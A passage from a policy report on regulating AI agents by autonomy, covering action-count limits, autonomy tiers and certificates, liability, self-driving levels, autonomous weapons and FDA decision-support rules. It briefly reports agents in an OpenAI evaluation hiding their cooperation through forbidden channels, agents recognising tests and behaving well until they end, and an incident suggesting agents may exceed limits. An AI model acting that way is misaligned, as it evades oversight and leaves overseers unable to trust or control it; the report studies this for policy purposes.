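So z is acceptable too. Osogami's examples of a distance are a factor of ten for compute, which would take a regulator from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP, and one extra step for actions.

Length is a poor measure of distance, though. Ten web searches and ten bank transfers have the same length, so the distance between them is zero and the assumption would make them equally dangerous, which they aren't. Osogami accepts that length is not a direct proxy for risk and argues only that longer limits leave room for more dangerous sequences. That is true, but it isn't enough to support the general justification. The argument from the two assumptions avoids this problem but requires evidence about every sequence of a given length.

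When several agents work together, Osogami replaces the sequence with an action graph, a map of how their actions depend on each other. A graph of N actions is acceptable once all graphs of N − 1 actions are strongly acceptable. A central controller can count its agents' actions, but agents without a controller would have to report their actions to each other. Osogami has no solution for agents that cooperate by chance. Agents that hide their cooperation, like those in OpenAI's evaluation that communicated through channels they weren't supposed to use, would be at least as difficult to handle.

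To apply the rule, a developer or deployer would send a regulator three filings before release. For the photo agent, they might look like this:

- **Action space:** the agent may open, label, move and delete photos in one library.
- **Autonomy limit:** it may delete 50 photos before the owner has to confirm, and only deletions count.
- **Safety evidence:** records and tests show that it made no serious mistakes in shorter runs.

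The regulator would review the filings and decide whether to allow the agent. Different kinds of agent could have different limits. Under a single limit for all agents, a photo library with 4,000 duplicates would require 80 confirmations to protect holiday pictures.

### What the limit would miss and what it would cost

One action by an agent can trigger many others. For example, an agent that writes and runs a program has taken two actions, but the program may send ten thousand emails. Osogami responds that an agent isn't ready for release if its possible actions are so open-ended that nobody can ensure each one is safe. If regulators applied this test strictly, it would keep programming agents such as Claude Code off the market, because nobody can list in advance what a newly written program will do. A looser application would let a developer hide almost any amount of autonomy inside one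 permitted action.

Two of Osogami's objections to measuring inference compute also apply to counting actions. A company could run a hundred copies of an agent for ten steps each. An agent could also save its work at the tenth step for a new agent to continue. Action graphs solve this if someone can see all the copies, but often only the business that assembled them can, as the previous section showed.

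Gathering the evidence would also take a lot of testing. An agent with 20 possible actions can perform them in 20¹⁰ different ten-step sequences, or about ten trillion, so testers could try only a sample. The following calculation is this report's, not Osogami's. If an agent's true failure rate is p, the chance that it passes n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when n ≈ 3/p, so n trials without a failure show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. To show that it is below one in a million, testers need about three million independent trials, all without a failure.

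If each trial took ten minutes, three million would take 57 years on one machine or three weeks on a thousand. A large company could afford that, but the trials would cover only one sequence length. Going from 10 permitted actions to 1,000 one step at a time would take 990 rounds and almost three billion trials. Doubling the limit after each round would take only seven rounds, but the regulator would have to trust a much bigger jump each time.

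No amount of funding could produce the right evidence, because nobody can safely test for a global catastrophe in the real world. Trials in a sealed environment only show how the agent behaves there, and Osogami acknowledges that an agent may recognise a test and behave well until it is over. Even a failure rate of one in a million may be too high, because an agent that ran a million times a day would fail about once a day.

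Osogami calls the proposal a baseline for further research and intends it to slow the growth of autonomy. It seems more useful as a regular checkpoint for agents with a short list of well-understood actions than as proof that an agent is safe. The counter should also be separate from the agent. Osogami suggests agents could track their own actions and shut down at the limit, but lists reliable stopping as an open question. The July incident also gives some reason to doubt that a capable agent will always stay within a limit.

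### Tiers, bans and certificates

The Future of Life Institute's tiers depend on how many of three traits a system has to a high degree. The Institute calls a system strong in autonomy if it can perform many-step tasks or take complex real-world actions without significant human oversight. A system is strong in generality if it has a wide range of uses and can learn new tasks, and strong in intelligence if it matches human experts at what it does best.

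| Tier | Trigger | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No strong trait | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | One strong trait | Nothing | Safety audits by national authorities |
| 2 | Two strong traits | Registration | Approval of an assessment showing that the risk of major harm is below a set level |
| 3 | All three | Approval of a safety and security plan | Mathematical proof that the system meets its specifications, including that people can control it |
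| 4 | More than 10²⁷ FLOP for training or 10²⁰ FLOP per second in use | Prohibited until countries agree to lift the cap | Prohibited until countries agree to lift the cap |

The tiers cover capable systems that a scale based only on autonomy would miss. A laboratory chatbot built on a leading model would be in Tier 2 because of its strong generality and intelligence, even though it never acts. The requirements before training would also apply early enough to cover accidents during testing.

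Counting traits, however, can put more duties on a good driverless car than on a bad one. The Institute considers driverless cars strong in autonomy but not in generality. One that drives as well as an expert is also strong in intelligence, which puts it in Tier 2, while one that drives badly stays in Tier 1 with fewer duties. The Institute worries mainly about losing control of AI, and skilled systems may well be harder to control. But for preventing ordinary accidents, the car that drives badly should have more duties, although an audit could still keep it off the road.

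For Tier 2, the Institute points to American nuclear power plants, whose operators must show that the annual risk of a meltdown is less than one in a million. Engineers can estimate that risk from the known failure rates of pumps and valves, without running millions of reactors. Neural networks don't have parts with known failure rates, so their developers would find it much harder to avoid running the three million trials. Tier 3, where today's best agents probably belong, would be even harder to meet. The Institute hopes that AI systems will soon write code that comes with a proof, but someone would first have to define mathematically what it means for an agent never to resist being turned off.

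Mitchell and colleagues went further in 2025 and argued that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents, because the risks to people grow as users give up control. A ban is simpler than a set of tiers because it needs only one threshold. But if "fully autonomous" means that the user has no way to intervene, a developer can avoid the ban by adding a pause button that nobody uses. Feng and colleagues also see possible exceptions for agents in closed simulations, where mistakes can't affect the outside world, and for tasks where human involvement demonstrably makes the results worse.

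Feng and colleagues prefer the certificates mentioned earlier, which would state the highest level on their scale of user roles at which an agent may operate. The outside body issuing them could be a government agency, a nonprofit or a company. The developer would submit a working agent with an "autonomy case", an argument, backed by evidence, that the agent stays at or below a certain level. The outside body would run its own private tests and either issue the certificate or ask for changes. These tests could focus on long-term planning in the most autonomous agents and on how well less autonomous agents judge when to consult their users.

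A certificate would apply only to a particular combination of model, prompts, tools and environment. Giving the agent a new tool would invalidate the certificate, although minor updates could get a faster review. Software companies change these things so often that renewals might become most of the work. Legal 500's *Meta's Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026) notes that an update which reduces human oversight can change how UK law applies to an agent, even if its purpose stays the same. UK regulators already expect companies to reassess such changes, even without certificates, and Meta has agreed to report to the data protection regulator as its personal agent, Muse, develops.

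Certificates also can't show how dangerous an agent is. Feng and colleagues imagine one agent that can earn money by itself and another that needs a person's approval to do it. The first has a higher level of autonomy, but if that approval takes only a click, the two carry about the same risk.

### Who should pay when an agent causes harm

A law could also apply only after an agent causes harm, and use the agent's autonomy to decide who pays. Interface bases its proposal on the UK's Automated Vehicles Act, which shifts responsibility away from the person in the car when the car drives itself. On Interface's own five-level scale of autonomy, users would be liable for most harm at levels 1 to 3 and for less at levels 4 and 5, where they have little control, although the brief's summary starts the shift at level 3. The companies that built the agent would often be jointly responsible, so a victim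 wouldn't have to work out which of them made the mistake. At level 5, courts might apply strict liability, meaning a developer pays even if it took reasonable care.

Interface argues that this would encourage developers to build better controls. If a level 5 agent brings more liability than a level 3 agent, developers have a reason to require approval for actions such as payments. But an approval step can shift liability to users without making anyone safer. A developer could add a button, watch users click it without reading, and then blame them for the result. To prevent this, courts would have to ask whether an ordinary person could really have caught the problem. Interface supports such a test and wants developers to include safeguards where human oversight is likely to fall short.

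Moral hazard is also a danger, because people take more risks when someone else will pay for the damage. A user who isn't liable for a level 5 agent may deploy it carelessly. Interface would therefore leave users with some responsibility for choosing an agent and deciding when to use it. User responsibility matters more for agents than for cars, because the UK authorises self-driving vehicles before they go on the road and no authority does the same for agents.

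British regulators have taken a firmer position on the businesses that deploy agents. On 30 October 2026, the regulators for competition, financial services, data protection and communications published a joint statement through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). The statement sets out how existing law applies to personal AI agents, according to DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026). Poultney's *Agentic AI Is Not Outside Existing Rules, Regulators Say* (2026) reports that organisations that deploy autonomous agents remain responsible for their use and for following the law. The regulators also want businesses to consider how customers give an agent permission and how they can put things right, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026).

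The reasoning is that the business chose what the agent could reach and which tools it could use. A Canadian tribunal took a similar view of a much simpler system, an Air Canada chatbot that gave a traveller wrong information about a discount. The airline argued that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own words, but the tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to pay.

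The regulators and Interface disagree less than they seem to, because Interface's "user" can be a consumer or a business. If the user is a shopper whose agent buys the wrong thing, both approaches can hold a company responsible. The approaches conflict when the user is a bank that runs a highly autonomous agent from another company. Interface would reduce the bank's liability because the bank has less control. The FCA says the bank remains just as responsible when it relies on another provider.

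Autonomy still affects what the bank has to do. The FCA expects firms to show that they understand "the degree of autonomy" of their systems, along with the risks and the controls needed to manage them. A more autonomous agent will probably require more work to meet that standard. MLex's *Challenges linked to agentic AI outpace existing oversight, say UK regulators* (2026) reported that some firms had asked for rules based on outcomes and tied to different levels of autonomy.

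Holding deployers responsible leaves open what the developers of the underlying model are liable for. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, sees important gaps in liability, especially for those developers. For example, a bank may have to compensate a customer for harm caused by a flaw that only the developer could have fixed. Interface suggests borrowing another idea from self-driving cars, which is to have an insurer pay the victim quickly and then recover the money from whoever was best placed to prevent the harm. The deployer would remain responsible to its customers, and the developer would still have a reason to fix the flaw.

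The European Commission's proposed Digital Fairness Act would keep consumers' rights the same however much autonomy they give a shopping agent. They could choose to confirm every contract, only some or none, according to William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026). But if a merchant pays the agent's provider for proposing a purchase, the agent would have to disclose this and ask for confirmation, even if the user had chosen not to confirm any contracts.

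## Driving and weapons, two fields that already grade by autonomy

Governments have graded cars and weapons by autonomy for more than a decade. California passed its autonomous-vehicle law in 2012, the same year the US Department of Defense issued its directive on autonomous weapons. In both fields, the main legal distinction is whether a machine can operate without a person's supervision or approval.

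### The six driving levels

Most driving rules take their terms from J3016, a standard from the engineering body SAE International. The table below combines SAE's chart, printed in Autonomous Vehicle Engineering's *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), with the definitions in *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a crash-reporting order from the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA.

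| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns, or helps for a moment, as emergency braking does | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed, but not both at once | Drives |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed together in some circumstances | Supervises constantly and steps in as needed |
| 3 | Does all the driving in some circumstances | Takes over when the system asks |
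| 4 | Does all the driving in some circumstances, with nobody on standby | Rides as a passenger |
| 5 | Does all the driving everywhere | Rides as a passenger |

The step from Level 2 to Level 3 changes the driver's job more than the car's behaviour. A Level 2 car may steer and brake for an hour without help, but its driver has to watch the road the whole time. A Level 3 driver only has to be ready to take over when the car signals.

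The level also depends on what the maker is trying to build. Under NHTSA's order, a prototype robotaxi counts as an automated driving system (Levels 3 to 5) even with a safety operator on board. That prototype can look identical to a customer's Level 2 car, because both have someone behind the wheel watching software drive, but the two are classified differently.

Blind-spot warnings are a form of decision support for drivers. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) excludes them from driving automation because they do none of the driving and leave the driver's role unchanged.

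### What changes at the line

Under the UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a car travels "autonomously" if its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring the car or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". The government may authorise a car that can do this safely and legally in at least some places. The safety principles for that decision must aim for a standard at least as high as that of careful and competent human drivers.

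Authorisation moves responsibility from the driver to a company. While the self-driving feature is on, the person in the driving seat is a "user-in-charge", who generally commits no offence if the car speeds or runs a red light. A Level 2 driver has no such immunity. The company named in the authorisation has general responsibility for keeping the car up to standard. The user's immunity ends if the car signals them to take over and the time allowed runs out. It also doesn't cover unpaid tolls, or a user who tampers with the car to make it drive itself where it isn't authorised to. A defendant who claims the immunity must prove they were a user-in-charge.

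Most of this is not yet in operation. According to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026), much of the Act still depended on further regulations in July 2026, and the government was consulting on draft safety principles until September. The Act bars ministers from authorising any car until those principles take effect, and without an authorised car nobody can be a user-in-charge. Permits for automated taxi and bus services, however, have been available since May. From 7 January 2027, companies may not market a car to British customers as "self-driving" or "driverless" unless the government has listed or authorised it as able to drive itself. This restriction mainly affects makers of Level 2 systems.

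California requires permits for autonomous vehicles. *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), 2026) says a company must test with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply to offer a commercial service. Each test phase takes at least 50,000 miles for an ordinary car and 500,000 for a heavy truck. The company must also submit a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (Sidley, 2026) explains that since July 2026, police have been able to issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The DMV can also restrict a fleet's size, speed, locations or weather conditions, but none of these rules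 apply to Level 2 cars.

Federal crash reporting rules treat Level 2 driver assistance and automated driving systems more alike. For both, companies must report a crash within five days if someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag opens, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. The rule applies if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before the crash, so it still covers a system that hands back control just before impact. For automated driving systems, companies must also report crashes in which a vehicle is towed, and send monthly reports on many minor crashes.

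In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA justified the extra reports by saying that these systems do the whole driving task without a driver. It rejected a request to exempt Level 2 systems because reports on them had already informed numerous investigations. Of the three regimes, this one would suffer least from a misplaced line between automation and assistance, since NHTSA receives reports of serious crashes on both sides of it.

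### How well drivers supervise

A line at Level 3 makes sense as a measure of risk if Level 2 drivers catch most of their cars' errors. But drivers tend to pay less attention as a system improves. Suppose one system makes a dangerous error every 10 miles and its nervous driver has a catch rate of 99.9%. An error gets through every 10,000 miles. A better system makes one every 1,000 miles, but its relaxed driver catches only 80% of them, so an error gets through every 5,000 miles. The better system is twice as dangerous, and both are Level 2. (The numbers are invented.)

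There is evidence that supervision fails. In April 2024, NHTSA closed an investigation of 956 crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system, was allegedly in use. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to respond to. The agency found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a role. Tesla had recalled about two million cars the previous December to add stronger warnings and controls, though it did not accept the agency's analysis.

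These crashes can't provide a catch rate, because a driver who brakes in time leaves no crash to investigate. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by American insurers, observed drivers more directly. In a 2024 study, 14 people new to Autopilot used it for over 12,000 miles in a month and triggered more than 3,800 attention warnings. They got faster at responding to the warnings, and some then went back to what they had been doing. The Institute also rated the safeguards against inattention in 14 partial automation systems and found 11 poor and only one acceptable.

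Level 2 cars don't necessarily crash more than ordinary ones just because drivers supervise them poorly. A tired driver may be safer in a car that stays in its lane. Tesla publishes figures showing fewer crashes per mile with Autopilot on than in average American driving, but people use Autopilot mostly on freeways, which have fewer crashes per mile anyway. The Institute studied insurance claims and crash records for Nissan and BMW systems and found little evidence that partial automation prevented crashes. Level 2 seems to be mainly a convenience, with its safety depending heavily on how well the car keeps its driver watching the road.

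The federal crash reports can't settle the matter either. NHTSA expects about 3,704 crash reports a year for Level 2 systems and 5,425 for automated driving systems. The second number is larger partly because it includes minor crashes that Level 2 makers don't have to report. Neither number comes with the miles driven, and NHTSA warns that the program isn't designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. NHTSA also notes on its data page that some companies had reported Level 2 systems as automated driving systems, and the reverse.

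### Waymo's crash record and its freeway ban

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has the most evidence from above the line. In its analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The company also claims a 95% reduction in serious crashes (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

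Waymo has an interest in the result, and it chose the comparison group. But even if comparable human drivers had only half as many injury crashes as Waymo assumed, its cars would still have 64% fewer, instead of 82% fewer. Waymo also has to report its crashes to NHTSA, so outsiders can check part of the calculation. The evidence is strong that its cars injure fewer people than human drivers do on the city streets where it has driven most.

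The figure can't be applied to freeways. Waymo first offered freeway rides to the public in November 2025 (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*). It paused them in May 2026 and resumed them in July (Engadget, *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, 2026), so the data through June include only about six months of public freeway service. A Waymo engineering director also told Baron that higher speeds make freeway collisions more severe.

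There is also too little data to compare deaths reliably. American drivers have recently killed a little over one person per 100 million miles, so even 270 million miles of ordinary driving would produce only about three deaths.

An injury-crash rate also leaves out harm that doesn't involve a crash, such as harm to a patient whose ambulance is delayed. Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) reported that in July 2026 NHTSA warned developers of "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other first responders. Some had blocked ambulances or driven into active emergency scenes.

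California acted on evidence of this kind on November 11, when the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Waymo suspended its freeway rides nationwide the same day. On November 5, three of its cars had entered a closed construction zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame, and the next day another had tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Waymo had already recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June over similar incidents, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, and the DMV said the November incidents came after Waymo had made corrections.

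Waymo replied that the construction-zone encounters involved no injuries or collisions (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). That is consistent with the ban, because California DMV's *Order to Adopt* defines an "imminent hazard" as a condition with a substantial likelihood of severe injury if the regulator waits to finish investigating. A car that drives among road workers can meet that definition before it hits anyone. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, welcomed the ban and called it "more of a firm hand than we've seen before", according to WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026).

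So a company's cars can be much safer than human drivers on average and still be dangerous in a particular place. Neither fact shows whether Level 4 is safer than Level 2, because Waymo compared its cars with human drivers, an unknown number of whom were using Level 2 systems. Answering that would require crash rates for both kinds of car on the same roads, with the same definition of a crash.

The DMV's ban addressed a specific weakness on one type of road, since Waymo's cars were just as autonomous on city streets, where they kept running. The autonomy line was still useful because it meant Waymo needed a permit, and the DMV could add a condition to that permit within a week. If a Level 2 system had the same weakness, the DMV would have no such permit to change. Police could ticket individual drivers, and NHTSA could investigate and seek a recall, which usually takes much longer.

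### The incentive to stay just below the line

A company that calls its system Level 2 avoids California's requirements for permits, test mileage and a safety case, and its customers remain responsible for the driving. The company therefore has a reason to keep a person as the nominal driver even if the software does nearly all the driving.

In December 2016, Uber began carrying passengers in San Francisco in self-driving Volvos without a test permit, with employees behind the wheel. Uber argued that the permit rules covered only cars that could drive without anyone monitoring them, and that its cars couldn't yet do that. The California DMV revoked the registrations of 16 cars, and Uber moved them to Arizona, which required no such permit. In March 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was looking at a phone. A California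 permit might not have prevented the crash, but the case shows that having a person monitor a car can add little safety.

Uber's argument would fail under California's current rules. A test car counts as autonomous whether or not someone on board is monitoring it, and the definition covers cars "designed with the goal" of reaching Level 3 or above. The DMV may use demonstrations, other regulators' reports and media coverage to classify a car.

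But a design goal is hard to prove. In late 2020, Tesla customers were testing software that could make turns and respond to traffic lights on city streets, part of a package named "Full Self-Driving". While Elon Musk was publicly predicting full autonomy within a year, Tesla's lawyers told the DMV that the feature was Level 2 and would remain so in its final release, because the driver had to supervise it constantly. The DMV accepted this at first, then told Tesla in early 2022 that it was reconsidering.

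Tesla's position was consistent with SAE's definitions, and a company shouldn't have to call its car driverless before it is. But the supervision requirement that kept Tesla outside the permit system also made its customers responsible for catching the software's mistakes. The UK's marketing rules deal with part of this problem by stopping a company from advertising a car as self-driving while telling regulators that it isn't.

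Companies can also keep a driver out of ordinary caution. Uber and the British company Wayve launched London's first robotaxi service in September 2026 using cars with private hire licences, which legally require a human driver (Popa, 2026, *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*). They did not use the new driverless permits. Eastern Eye's *Sadiq Khan warns of congestion and job losses* reports that a competitor, Freenow by Lyft, hopes to run driverless taxis in London as early as next year. The permits may therefore attract companies once their cars are ready.

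### Which weapons need senior approval

The US Department of Defense draws a similar line in Directive 3000.09, which it rewrote in January 2023. A weapon counts as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, even if an operator is watching and can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the line falls between level 5 (acting with approval) and level 6 (acting unless vetoed).

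The semi-autonomous category is broad. It includes "fire and forget" missiles, which home in by themselves on a target the operator has chosen. As long as the operator chooses what to attack, it also includes weapons with software that finds and identifies possible targets, points them out to the operator, ranks the selected ones and times the shot.

Autonomous weapons generally need approval from senior officials twice, before formal development and again before the military fields them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research before development and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding. The deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need.

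Some autonomous weapons are exempt from the review. A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles under human supervision doesn't need it, because no crew could approve each shot in time. Certain systems that use non-lethal force against equipment are also exempt. The department therefore considers what a weapon attacks and why, as well as how autonomous it is. All weapons with autonomous functions, including semi-autonomous ones, must be tested and must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

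Software that only recommends targets falls largely outside the directive. If it is built into a weapon, it makes the weapon at most semi-autonomous, so the senior review doesn't apply. If it runs on an analyst's computer and sends a list to a commander, it isn't a weapon system. The laws of war and the military's usual procedures for approving targets still apply to the attack.

One argument for this line is that a commander may know facts that are missing from the software's data, such as that a building has recently become a shelter. The law of war requires judgments about civilian harm that depend on such facts. A person who makes a bad decision can also be held responsible for it. Better software might also protect civilians by finding signs of their presence that an analyst would miss. And it is fairly easy to check whether a weapon can fire at a target that nobody selected.

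People who study targeting software object that the commander may have no time to add anything. In 2024, the legal scholars Marta Bo and Jessica Dorsey argued that the speed and scale of these systems threaten the care that the law of war demands. The same year, researchers at Georgetown University reported on an American army corps that used the Maven Smart System to help find and manage targets. With it, about 20 people did targeting work that took around 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. The corps wanted to be able to make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, which, shared equally among 20 people, would leave 72 seconds for each decision.

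The best-known allegations concern Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024, the Israeli magazine +972 published interviews with six intelligence officers about software called Lavender. They said it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army used its output despite knowing it was wrong in about 10% of cases. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that it was a man. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described the software as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts examined each target independently.

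The accounts conflict, and outsiders can't inspect the system. But if the officers were right, Lavender would still be decision support, because a person approved every target. A 10% error rate across 37,000 names would mean about 3,700 people wrongly marked, and automation bias could keep reviewers from catching many of them. An autonomous gun guarding a ship would probably kill far fewer people by mistake. The directive's distinction correctly identifies weapons that can kill without anyone's approval, but it doesn't reliably predict how many wrongful deaths a system may cause. The department could keep the distinction and still require tests of targeting software's error rate, or limit how many recommendations one person may approve in an hour.

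The line was still in use in 2026, when the department and Anthropic had a dispute over military uses of Anthropic's models. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out fully autonomous weapons, because it considered current AI too unreliable to control them. It had no general objection to decision support, and the military was already using its models for intelligence analysis and operational planning. The department wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose. OpenAI then made an agreement with the department in February, which cites the 2023 directive and bars using OpenAI's models to direct autonomous weapons where law or department policy requires human control.

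## The argument for lighter rules on decision support

The Pentagon's directive goes easy on software that only recommends targets. US medical regulators are similarly lenient towards some software that only advises doctors. The argument for treating advice lightly goes like this:

1. Advice does nothing until a person acts on it.
2. That person can judge the advice and reject it if it's wrong.
3. That person means well and answers for the result.
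4. Review before sale is expensive and delays useful tools.
5. The law should therefore let tools that only advise reach their users with little or no review.

This argument fits medicine well because the person who gets the advice usually has years of training and can lose their licence or be sued by a patient.

The claim that advice does nothing by itself is almost true by definition, but it leaves out the harm that missing advice can cause. A doctor who relies on software to flag dangerous drug combinations may prescribe one that the software doesn't flag. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, counts both this and following bad advice as automation bias.

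### Who makes the case

Scott Gottlieb, who led the FDA from 2017 to 2019, argued in *New FDA Policies Could Limit the Full Value of AI in Medicine* (2025) that tools should skip review before sale if they add to what clinicians know and don't diagnose or treat on their own. He was mainly worried that adding an AI that reads a patient's whole file could cause an entire electronic medical record system to be regulated as a medical device, so its maker might leave the AI out. Gottlieb wrote that many makers had already limited their software for this reason. He would still have the FDA set criteria for design and validation and check how the tools perform in real use. Healthcare Dive noted that he is a partner at a venture capital firm and sits on the board of Tempus AI, so he may gain from lighter rules.

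The Clinical Decision Support Coalition, whose members include software developers, asked the FDA to withdraw its stricter 2022 guidance. Fox reported in *CDS Coalition requests FDA rescind final decision support guidance* that the coalition complained the agency had flagrantly disregarded Congress's intent. But the industry was divided. According to MedTech Dive, the Mayo Clinic and Bayesian Health, which makes software to detect sepsis, found the guidance helpfully clear.

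FDA review clearly doesn't keep medical AI in general off the market. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) counts more than 1,450 AI-enabled devices that the agency had authorised by the end of 2025, including 295 that year. No such count can include tools that nobody built, so it can't show whether review deterred some useful ones. Fewer than 2% of the devices had support from randomised trials, so most makers won authorisation without the most expensive kind of evidence.

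The cost probably matters most to small companies. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) argues that gathering evidence before sale can bankrupt a company, which has to pay for studies before it earns anything. Innolitics is a consultancy that prepares FDA submissions, so it knows the costs well and has clients who want them lowered. If these early costs are the problem, cheaper review would help as much as an exemption.

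A study that Gottlieb cites makes his argument harder to defend. In it, a chatbot reasoned better about cases than the participating doctors did, but giving doctors the chatbot didn't significantly improve their decisions. Gottlieb may be right that this was partly because doctors had to open the chatbot separately from the patient's record. But if a tool reasons better than its user, the user's judgement is weak protection against its mistakes. The case for the tool then depends on its accuracy, which review before sale is supposed to check.

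### What US law exempts

In 2016, Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which excludes decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device if it passes four tests. The short names in this table are informal, but the content follows FDA's guidance on the law, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026).

| Test | What the maker must intend |
|---|---|
| Inputs | The software does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test instrument, or a pattern or signal from a system such as a heart monitor |
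| Information | It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines |
| Recommendation | It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition |
| Review | The professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation, and so doesn't rely primarily on it when deciding about a patient |

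Software that fails any of these tests remains a device. A maker that believes its software passes all four can sell it without asking the FDA first.

The inputs test has little to do with who makes the decision. A program that marks a suspicious spot on a scan is a device, even if a radiologist reads the same scan and makes every decision. The type of data can matter more than what it measures. A single blood glucose result in a patient's record counts as information, while a stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor counts as a pattern.

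Of the law's criteria, the review test comes closest to checking whether the user can judge the advice. The FDA recommends that makers explain in plain language what data the software uses, how they developed the software and how well it performed in clinical studies. It also recommends that the software alert the clinician when an expected input, such as a lab result, is missing from the record.

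In two of the agency's examples, this explanation determines whether a program is a device. One program ranks chemotherapy drugs using a database of clinical studies. It isn't a device, because it gives the doctor the full study reports and points out which studies best match the patient. Another program ranks treatments for depression using the same kind of database, but it is a device because it leaves out the full reports and doesn't identify the closest matches. An autonomy scale would give both programs the same rating, since each produces a ranked list and leaves the choice to the doctor.

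Language models may make this test harder to apply, because a model can write a convincing explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer. A doctor could still check the explanation against a published guideline. It is unclear whether that counts as reviewing "the basis" of the recommendation, and the guidance mentions AI techniques only in passing.

### The January 2026 guidance

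On January 6, 2026, the FDA replaced its 2022 guidance without asking for public comment, and it reissued the new version with a small correction later that month. According to the National Law Review, then-Commissioner Martin Makary said the agency was getting "out of the way" of tools that doctors find useful.

The biggest change concerns software that gives a single recommendation. Under the 2022 guidance, a program that named one treatment was a device, while one that listed several could be exempt. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the rule seemed to require a list even when only one option was medically appropriate. A developer could have complied by adding poor options.

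The FDA now says it won't enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. One example is a program that suggests a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. Such a program still technically fails the recommendation test. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that the agency can therefore start enforcing the requirements later without changing how it reads the law. The guidance also doesn't explain how a developer should establish that only one option is appropriate, which doctors often disagree about.

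Software for time-critical decisions is still a device, although the FDA moved most of its discussion of such decisions from the recommendation test to the review test. The agency reasons that a doctor in a hurry can't check the basis of a recommendation and is more likely to accept it. A program that sounds an alarm for sepsis is therefore a device, while one that estimates a patient's risk of dying within 90 days or a year of a lung transplant can avoid enforcement. The guidance sets no cutoff in hours or days for what counts as time-critical.

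Good advice may also save the most lives in emergencies, so this rule has a drawback. But it fits the argument for leniency, which depends on the user having a chance to judge the advice. Emergency software is still allowed under the rule, but it has to go through the normal process for devices.

Covington describes the guidance as silent on tools for patients because the FDA announced no new policy for them. The guidance does state that software giving recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device. Under some older policies, the FDA still doesn't enforce the rules against makers of low-risk software, but the Cures Act exclusion covers only advice to professionals. A recommendation that is exempt when software gives it to a doctor can therefore be regulated when software gives it to a patient.

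Lawyers and doctors disagree about how much the guidance matters. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the updates incremental. Morgan (2026), in *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now*, warns that many generative AI tools that suggest diagnoses or take medical histories could now reach clinics without FDA vetting. Both can be true, because the legal tests barely changed, but makers can now sell tools that give a single diagnosis or risk score much more freely, and such tools are common. How many unvetted tools reach clinics will depend largely on how honestly makers apply the review test to their own products.

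### A heart-risk score, altered until it fails

One of the FDA's examples is a program that estimates a patient's risk of future heart trouble from their weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test called BNP. It shows the estimate to a doctor.

The program passes the inputs test because the BNP result is already a number in the record, and the information test because doctors routinely use all of this data. Strictly speaking, it fails the recommendation test because a risk score is a specific output, but the FDA now tolerates this kind of failure. It passes the review test if it shows the doctor which factors raised the score and which studies support it.

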